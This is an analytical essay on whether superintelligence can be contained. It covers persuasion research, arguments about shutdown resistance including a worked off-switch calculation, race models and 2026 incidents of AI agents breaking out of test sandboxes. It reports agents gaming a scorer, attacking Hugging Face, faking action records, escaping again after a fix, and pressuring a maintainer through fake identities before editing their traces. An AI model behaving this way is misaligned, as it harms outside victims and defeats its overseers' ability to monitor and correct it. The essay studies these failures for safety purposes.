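The theorem applies as much to phone apps as to superintelligence. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* acknowledges that people run billions of programs with no formal guarantee, but with practical confidence, that none of them will start a nuclear war. It doubts that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but computability theory cannot settle that question. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, also concludes that the argument does not rule out practical work on safety.

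### Persuasion

The people outside a technically perfect containment system may still be its weakest point. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how well current models persuade people. Their four experiments, supported by the UK AI Security Institute, involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

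The AI faced strong human competition. Some of the laypeople had come through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

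| Persuaders | Number | Average shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Laypeople from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | 6 | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. It improved their results by about one point, which could easily have been chance. Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages made much more difference. The debaters had averaged 54 words and 95 seconds per message, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When held to roughly human length and speed, the AI only tied with the coached debaters.

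Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came from how much information it could provide. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when they slowed it down. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group's, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

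After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. That is reassuring about politics but less so about containment, because an AI would need to persuade an operator only once to let it out.

Still, moving a stranger's opinion of a policy by 13 points is very different from getting a trained operator to break a rule. The participants had little at stake, and nobody had warned them that their partner might try to manipulate them. The experiment is stronger evidence that expertise offers little protection against being out-argued than that a guard could be persuaded to let a system out. It also suggests that restricting a system's output would reduce its influence, at least for current models, though the restriction would also make the system less useful. A superintelligence might be more persuasive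 with the same number of words.

### Reliance on alignment

If people can't seal off a useful system, their safety depends largely on its goals, which is why many researchers think safety must come mainly from alignment. Bostrom's methods of shaping a system's goals, which he calls motivation selection, include programming ethical rules directly, teaching the system to stay within modest limits, and giving it a procedure for finding better moral rules than its makers could write down.

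Simple instructions can go badly wrong. Alfonseca and colleagues repeat an example in which a superintelligence told to maximise happiness destroys all life and runs computer simulations of happy thoughts instead. Training a system by example avoids the need to write down a perfect rule, but Rendall and colleagues explain that it rewards the system for doing what the trainer wants, whatever the system's reason. One system might tell the truth because it aims to be honest, and another because it expects someone to check. They would behave identically in training but could behave very differently afterwards. Oversight by people or weaker AI systems also becomes less reliable as the gap in capability grows.

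Military competition adds the question of whose aims a system should share. Rendall and colleagues expect states to demand AI that serves their own interests, not humanity's. A weapon that faithfully carried out a government's plan of conquest would be aligned in the usual sense but would still harm its victims. Rendall and colleagues also worry that early success with alignment could make governments complacent, much as decades without nuclear war have made people assume that deterrence will always work.

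### Resistance to shutdown

The main reason to expect trouble from a misaligned system is that almost any aim gives it a reason to prevent a shutdown. Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Bostrom later developed it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee, which it can't do once it is switched off. By the same reasoning, a system would usually be more likely to achieve its aims if it kept them unchanged and acquired more resources.

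Suppose a system has a 90% chance of completing its task if it keeps running, but there is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off first. Its chance of success is 80% of 90%, or 72%. Now suppose it could disable its off switch, with a 5% chance that the operators would catch it and shut it down at once. Its chance of success would rise to 95% of 90%, or 85.5%, so it will disable the switch if completing the task is all that matters to it.

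If the system had a 30% chance of being caught, its chance of success would fall to 63%, and it would do better to leave the switch alone. It would therefore make what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, cooperating while it was weak and resisting once it was skilled enough to avoid detection, without any change in its aims.

Rendall and colleagues compare the argument to neorealism, a school of international relations theory which holds that states seek power to survive, whatever else they want. They add that people and AI could end up in a security dilemma. People might fear that the AI would gain the upper hand, the AI might expect them to shut it down, and each might have an incentive to strike first even though both would prefer to cooperate.

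Critics reply that the calculation assumes a system that pursues one aim as effectively as possible, and that a model that has learned to follow instructions may not work like that. They add that a system's aims might be too limited to give it a reason to resist. If it aims only to answer the current question, being switched off tomorrow doesn't matter. They also argue that developers can train a system to accept shutdown, so that disabling the switch would go against its own aims. Some philosophers, such as Adam Bales, doubt that having a reason to seek power is enough to show that AI would take over.

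These replies weaken the argument but don't refute it. They show that a superintelligence need not resist shutdown, but developers would have to make sure that theirs didn't, and their training methods can't reliably distinguish real acceptance of shutdown from pretence. Military use also makes limited aims less likely. An army would want a system that could pursue a campaign for months and keep working while an enemy tried to disable it, and the system would need much the same skills to resist its own operators. Real break-ins by AI agents in 2026 provide some evidence of how current systems treat limits that block them.

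### The case that control would fail

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the pessimistic case most starkly in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that because developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, the systems end up with aims nobody chose. Those aims might fit human wishes well enough in training but conflict with them once the system had new options. They don't claim to know how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, just as a chess beginner can't predict how a grandmaster will win.

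The physicist Anthony Aguirre applies a similar view to the race in *Control Inversion* (2025), arguing that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it to their builders. If so, a government that won the race would have given its power away. Rendall and colleagues cite an earlier essay of his when they compare people who hope to control a hostile superintelligence to small children trying to control an adult. The comparison is imperfect, since children don't build adults, choose how to train them or test thousands of copies before releasing one.

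In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) points out that nobody has formally established that people could control AGI or superintelligence, and draws on several fields to argue that they could not control it fully. People don't fully control aircraft or banks either, but partial control may not be enough if a single failure would be irreversible.

In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, who was trying to build superintelligence as Meta's chief AI officer and had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy*, gave a similar warning. In an essay on X, quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he found it "hard to imagine" people keeping control over unlimited recursive self-improvement, or over a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. He believes models are already intelligent enough to surpass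 people in every field and lack only specialised knowledge, practical connections and experiments. As evidence he pointed to a recent proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) credits the proof to an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude.

Wang did not conclude that disaster was certain. He called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable, and said people could have more power over their lives if the industry left its "default path". He offered no detailed argument that control would fail. A company can benefit from describing its technology as immensely powerful, though executives rarely promote a product by doubting that anyone could control it.

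### The case that control is possible

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change the world, and argue that people can decide how much power to give AI systems however intelligent the systems become. They expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. They also think people can control AI in many ways that don't require perfect alignment or perfect containment, and that engineers have long experience making dangerous technology reasonably safe.

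Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest in peacetime, when a hospital or bank can take years to decide how far to trust a new system. It is weaker in a military race, because a state that withholds power from its systems may fear losing to one that doesn't. So even if they are right that people could protect themselves by withholding that power, a race could lead governments to give up the protection.

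Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, doubts that today's language models will lead to human-level intelligence. He also argues that the wish to dominate comes from our evolution as social animals, not from intelligence, and that engineers can build more capable systems whose objectives include firm limits. But the argument that an AI would resist shutdown doesn't assume any wish to dominate. The coffee robot resists only because it can't fetch the coffee once it is switched off. Engineers would also have to give the system the right limits, which is the alignment problem.

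Others expect AI itself to make the problem easier. If models can do alignment research, each generation might help to align the next, and the work could keep pace with AI's capabilities. Anthropic's August 2026 work on automated alignment researchers pursues this idea. Its great advantage is that no person needs to understand a superintelligence all at once. But the first models in the chain would have to be trustworthy, and someone would have to judge whether their results were sound. A cartoon in the paper by Alfonseca and colleagues makes the same point with a series of ever more powerful AIs. People have to trust the most powerful one because they can't build anything better to check it. The plan also takes time, which a developer in a race might not think it has.

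Surveys confirm that researchers disagree. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. According to Rendall and colleagues, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The respondents' combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. The answers predate much of the progress that now worries people like Wang, and publishing AI research doesn't make someone an expert on whether a superintelligence could be controlled.

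## What did the AI break-ins of 2026 show about containment?

Several times in 2026, AI agents got into computer systems they were not meant to touch. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to work through many steps on its own. The best-documented incidents happened while developers or government testers were measuring how well new models could hack. These cases are valuable evidence because arguments about containing a superintelligence had previously relied mostly on theory, though none of the agents was close to superintelligence.

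Most of what the public knows comes from the organisations that ran the agents. They have the fullest records but also an interest in how people see the break-ins. The main accounts are OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In another case, OpenAI agents took over a German wiki, and Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters broke the story.

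| Date (2026) | Developer | What the agents reached | Stated cause | Who noticed | Time to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI | Part of Hugging Face's live systems, including private code and data | Agents trying to cheat on a hacking test exploited unknown software flaws | Hugging Face; OpenAI found its own link on 20 July | Hugging Face: 3 days after the attack ended; OpenAI: 8 days |
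| From April | Anthropic | Systems of three organisations | A misunderstanding left a test connected to the internet | Anthropic, in a review on 23–24 July | About three months after the earliest incident; 6 days after the review found all three |
| 25–28 July | Anthropic and OpenAI (AISI ran the tests) | GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and several real people | Hard tasks, open internet access and no instructions about its use | AISI's security team, on 28 July | AISI published after notifying GitHub |
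| Public by early September | OpenAI | A German wiki | "Misalignment", according to OpenAI | Some OpenAI employees, then Reuters | Weeks, according to unnamed employees |

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test called ExploitGym. The test gives a model a known software weakness, which it must use to obtain a secret string of text called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it had turned off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. It relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct connection to the internet. But the agents could install software through an internal service that fetched it from outside.

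Two models took part. One was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than the one OpenAI sells. The other did most of the damage. It was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents, and had never planned to release.

Many of the agents had tasks they probably couldn't complete. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from this unsolved group.

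The best account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR, which tests AI models, and one at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, but some discovered that they could leave messages for one another on the service that supplied their software. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one agent wrote in its reasoning. About 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

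When OpenAI (2026) first described the attack, it said the models had wanted to take test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly looking for records from other runs, which they hoped would show how an automated scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without doing the task. But they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail anyone who had not used the intended weakness, so they held back from submitting the flag and looked for ways to deceive the scorer.

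In fact, the scorer made no such check. As far as Wijk and colleagues can tell, the agents could have passed by submitting their flags.

The agents organised themselves. One gave out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited volunteers for experiments that might ruin the volunteer's own chance of passing. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but thought the research would be useful and wanted to help their peers.

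In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one of Hugging Face's machines to having administrator-level control in several parts of its network. They also downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with public models and datasets.

Hugging Face, not OpenAI, stopped the attack by cutting off the agents' access on 13 July. The attack had already weakened early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents' runs ended at once for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine.

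The independent investigation had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI models they call "often-unreliable". Their counts are therefore estimates, but many of their claims about the agents' motives rest on reasoning the agents wrote down at the time.

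### Who knew, and when

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. During training in May, agents began leaving notes for one another on the same service, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed both at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

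Late on 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. Responders then found that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions. But the people leading the response did not know how important the message board was, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents had used it to reach the internet again.

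The delay probably also made the model harder to contain. OpenAI was still training it while agents could use the first message board and get online, and the training sometimes rewarded them for finding tools they were not supposed to have. OpenAI later found that such behaviour had increased during a training run. So when people overlook a gap in containment, the next model may learn to look for gaps.

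Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible. Its staff had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff used Zhipu's freely available GLM-5.2 instead.

The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert because agents were attacking OpenAI's own research network. While investigating, OpenAI found some Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in response to the intrusion. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) says this was how OpenAI found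 out that it was responsible for the intrusion.

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July and later stopped all work with the research model. Its first statement said that its own security team had discovered the activity. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had already found, stopped and announced the intrusion. Nearly eight weeks had passed since someone at OpenAI first saw agents getting online. The dates of OpenAI's internal warnings come from OpenAI itself, because the independent investigation did not cover how the company handled the incident.

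### Tests connected to the internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs for similar behaviour. It found six runs in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In each run, Claude's task was to find hidden information on an invented company's network. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were connected because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

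The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, attacked a real company because its invented target had the same name as a working web address. In all four of its runs, it eventually recognised that the company was real, but that never led it to stop.

Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. It had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. An internal test model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but admits that three incidents are too few to be confident.

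Neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. The earliest incidents, in April, had gone unnoticed for about three months and might have stayed unnoticed if OpenAI had kept quiet.

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters to see what a capable attacker could do. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations that the testers had not approved. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. No agent broke out of AISI's sandboxes, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also notes.

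In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake online identities and used them to press the project's human maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer still refused the code.

The agent tried to deceive someone although nobody had told it to, which is some evidence that an AI might try to talk its way past a human guard. A careful person stopped it. AISI found this only partly reassuring, because in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

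The agents also helped one another. One left instructions and accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. To keep AI systems from cooperating, developers may therefore have to control what each system leaves behind as well as its direct connections to the others.

AISI blames the misbehaviour partly on the design of its test. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no legitimate solution, and nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet. But some agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic three days after the behaviour began and ended every run within an hour. This was the fastest response among these cases, although the team was monitoring the network in general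 and nobody was watching the test as it ran.

### What each cause implies

These incidents had several causes, which support different conclusions about containment.

Misconfigured tests explain most of what happened at Anthropic. Its models could get online without passing any barrier, so the incidents don't show whether Claude could escape from a sound sandbox. They are better evidence about people, because two companies that regularly test dangerous capabilities both failed to notice for about three months that a connection was open. Checking connections before every test would correct this mistake, but a plan for containing a superintelligence would also have to work despite mistakes nobody had thought to check for.

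All three organisations had also deliberately switched off safeguards, so the incidents probably overstate the danger from publicly available models. In OpenAI's experiments after the attack, agents could become more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did. These are the companies' own claims, but they are plausible because the safeguards are meant to prevent this kind of hacking.

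Filters that stop an AI from hacking would be less reassuring in a military project, because armed forces that wanted the AI to attack enemy computers could not use them. Developers also have reason to test each new model without its filters, because otherwise they can't tell what it can do. A model may therefore be most dangerous before its release, when only its developer knows it exists.

The Hugging Face attack is the clearest case of agents escaping a barrier built to contain them. They used flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's makers knew about, and they escaped again after OpenAI repaired the barrier. The attack shows that current models can sometimes defeat a containment system that competent engineers trust.

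The agents escaped from OpenAI's sandbox through an opening that was there because they needed software to do their work. This is the boxing trade-off in practice. The escape doesn't show that they could get out of a completely sealed computer. After the attack, OpenAI removed the service they had escaped through and, at first, blocked all outgoing connections from the sandbox.

### The inference to superintelligence

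The strongest reason not to draw large conclusions from the break-ins is that they involved ordinary security faults. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the techniques in the Hugging Face attack were familiar, and that old remedies still apply, such as giving each program no more access than it needs. Only the operator's speed and autonomy were new. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maker and worked with it to fix them. If containment is ordinary engineering, people can learn from each failure and build better containment.

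The agents were also flawed strategists. They misunderstood the scoring, crashed some of their own runs, and found no general way to fool the scorer during the period that Wijk and colleagues studied. They did not appear to seek power for its own sake. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic saw no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own.

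But a system can also gather resources as a means to some other aim, as Omohundro predicted. The OpenAI agents collected passwords, recruited allies and took control of other people's computers to pass a test. The evidence is less clear for his other prediction, that a system will try to keep running, because some agents joined experiments that could end their runs. At least some of those agents had little to lose, since they were nearly out of budget or believed they had already spoiled their chance of passing.

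More worryingly, these agents got out even though they were much weaker than a superintelligence. Repairing flaws keeps a system contained only if people find the flaws before the system does. OpenAI now wants to use its own models to search for weaknesses, which could help a great deal. But if the system inside the sandbox were more capable than those models, it might find flaws that they had missed.

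Better monitoring might also catch an escape early. OpenAI says its new monitoring, which examines agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Monitoring reasoning works as long as agents write down what they are really doing. In July they mostly did, even when planning to deceive the scorer.

The agents were also learning to fake records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained such fakes. All the fakes they found were small tests, apparently meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people, but the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler ones. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". A system that understood how people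 were monitoring it and had a reason to deceive them might leave much less evidence.

Outsiders played a large part in exposing these incidents. Hugging Face found and announced the attack on its systems, and OpenAI's announcement five days later led Anthropic to examine its own records. Reuters exposed the wiki case. According to Fortune's September article, unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks but executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. AISI is the main exception, since it caught its own agents and published the results.

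Fewer outsiders would be able to notice if a secret military project lost control of its AI agents. The project's staff could not easily talk to reporters, and other laboratories would hear no announcement that might prompt them to check their own systems. If the agents broke into a foreign network, the victims might well notice, but they could easily mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. Hugging Face did not learn that OpenAI's model had attacked it until at least four days after announcing the intrusion, even though the two companies were on good terms and OpenAI was its customer. Hostile governments would find it much harder to share the information needed to identify the source of an attack.

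The offline networks that armed forces already run would have prevented the attacks on Hugging Face, the three organisations and the GitHub users, because the agents needed the internet to reach their targets. But a system built to attack enemy computers would need some route to them, and it might use that route for other purposes.

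## Does competition make developers take less care?

OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July 2026 within three days of discovering that its agents had taken control of part of its systems. It may have hurried because of its rivals, or its staff may have underestimated the danger. We can't tell which from this case alone, because we can't see what OpenAI would have done without competitors. Researchers have built mathematical models in which they can vary the level of competition, and the conduct of AI companies in 2026 offers a rough test of these models.

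### A model of corner-cutting

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams hurrying to build the first powerful AI. Their model works as follows:

- Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, which measures how good it is at building AI. It is a random number between 0 and *µ*, and every value in that range is equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions).
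- A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

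In the model, a team with no rivals would take complete precautions because it would win however slowly it worked, so all the danger comes from competition.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. When every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team wins. Its level of safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

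For example, suppose that two teams have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.8, and that their enmity is 0.5.

1. If the leader takes complete precautions, its score is 1.0 − 1 = 0. The second team can beat that with a safety level just under 0.8, which is worth almost 0.8 to it. Letting the leader win would be worth only 0.5, so it cuts corners.
2. The leader can win again by reducing its own safety a little. The second team then reduces its safety further, and so on.
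3. This stops when the leader's safety has fallen to 0.4. To win now, the second team would have to go below 0.2, which would be worth less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so cutting more corners no longer pays.

The leader wins, but with a 60% chance of disaster. If its lead were 0.1 instead of 0.2, it could afford a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80%. The formula gives these results for other cases:

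| Leader's advantage in capability | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Racing leaves both teams worse off. If both took complete precautions, the leader would win safely, which would be worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to its rival. Racing lowers their expected payoffs to 0.4 and 0.2. But if the leader slowed down to take those precautions, the second team would be tempted to overtake it.

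The percentages are not forecasts. Nobody knows how to measure enmity between two laboratories on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model assumes that precautions slow a team down. Miles Brundage's point about customers rewarding careful firms suggests that some precautions don't. The model also assumes that every team understands the danger. A team that wrongly thought its AI was safe might take even less care than the formula predicts.

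### What rivals know about each other

In this model, the race is often more dangerous when competitors know how far along the others are, even though that knowledge might keep them from hurrying out of groundless fear. The next table applies the paper's formulas to teams with maximum enmity whose capabilities range from 0 to 4, a range wide enough that skill usually matters more than corner-cutting.

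| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% |

When each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful because they will probably win anyway, but weak teams take risks. A reckless team can therefore win only if all the teams are weak, which is uncommon. When everyone's capability is public, the winner is reckless whenever the best two teams are close, which happens more often. Teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, can't tell whether they are weak or closely matched, so they have less reason to take risks.

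But public information can be safer than private information when enmity between the teams is low and skill matters little. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams share more information in those conditions and keep secrets when enmity is high, though they note that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

Adding teams usually increases the danger, because a close rival becomes more likely. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. If capabilities range from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 4, the chance of disaster is about 1.3% with two teams but 0.5% with five, since it is unlikely that all five are weak.

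### Luck and the end of the race

In real research, the better team sometimes loses. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds this to the model with a number, *m*, that sets how much a higher score improves a state's chance of winning. When two states race, the one whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)). With a lead of 0.2, it wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 77% when *m* is 6, and 98% when *m* is 20.

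Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small gain from cutting corners greatly affects who wins. When luck matters more, cutting corners still risks disaster but only slightly improves a state's chance of winning. Decisiveness also affects whether sharing information makes a race safer. In an example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and his co-authors found that public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m*, the measure of decisiveness, was above 6. Below that, openness helped, mainly because states that learned they were far apart competed less.

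The early work on the atomic bomb illustrates the change from an uncertain race to a decisive one. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast when they would have a bomb. Secrecy increased, and spending on the project rose to 0.4% of US GDP by 1944. The example fits the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose it as an illustration, and the United States' entry into the war in the meantime may also explain the increased secrecy and spending.

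AI might become more decisive in the same way. Developers can already predict fairly well how much more computing power will improve a model, but nobody knows whether superintelligence also requires a new idea. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that believing exaggerated claims of rapid, certain progress can itself make a race more dangerous. Their example in 2023 was excitement about language models, which now looks like a poor choice.

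They also considered races in which either side can cause a disaster. If each state runs its own dangerous tests, both take less care than in the original model, because each suffers from the other's carelessness and gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This is closer to AI today, because a company can do harm long before anyone wins the race. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

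### When safety research backfires

Better safety methods can encourage a state to use a technology it would otherwise have avoided. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) call this risk compensation in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

Suppose a state can deploy a modest AI weapon with a 5% chance of disaster or a powerful one with a 20% chance, and would accept a risk of up to 18% for the powerful one. It chooses the modest weapon. Researchers then reduce the powerful weapon's risk to 15%, so the state switches to it, and the chance of disaster rises from 5% to 15%. The safety research would have made everyone safer only if it had reduced the powerful weapon's risk below 5%.

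If the state had already been using the powerful weapon, the same research would have reduced the risk from 20% to 15%. The argument therefore gives little reason to stop working on alignment while AI companies are deploying almost the most capable systems they can build. The argument is more worrying for uses that people still avoid because of the danger. An army that refuses to let AI choose targets might start allowing it if the AI's reliability partly improved.

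Stafford and colleagues also disagree with Armstrong's earlier model about close races. In their model, states learn to use a technology more safely over time. A state that is behind, but capable enough to have a chance of winning, may gamble on a version it doesn't yet understand if it is bitterly hostile to the leader. If it catches up, it can compete without gambling, so the danger falls. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is weak, the state behind waits instead, and the danger rises if it catches up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) agrees with Armstrong that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when two states are level.

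This disagreement matters for policy towards China. If Armstrong is right, American export controls on chips make the race safer by preserving a comfortable lead. If Stafford is right and the two countries are hostile enough, the controls might keep China in the most dangerous position, close enough to hope for victory but too far behind to win carefully. Which model fits depends partly on whether Chinese developers would use extra chips to take more care or only to go faster, which we can't learn from either model.

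The models suggest that rivals at home may matter more than rivals abroad. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, while Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trail by about seven months. Since the formula divides the lead by the enmity, a company two months ahead of its closest rival is under more pressure than a country seven months ahead, unless the enmity is at least three and a half times as great between the countries as between the companies. A truce between the United States and China might therefore improve safety less than people expect.

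### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, is the clearest case of a developer making its precautions depend on whether it is ahead of its competitors. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. The original policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

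Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to Semafor and the newsletter Transformer, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy has a separate appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors". *The Wall Street Journal* blamed competition for the change. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought this explanation was oversimplified but not wrong.

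The new rule closely resembles the formula in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a leader can take only as much care as its lead allows. The rule is unusually direct evidence of competitive pressure, because a company that advertises its concern for safety wrote the condition into its own policy. But the old promise may have been weaker than it sounded, since Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals did not make similar commitments.

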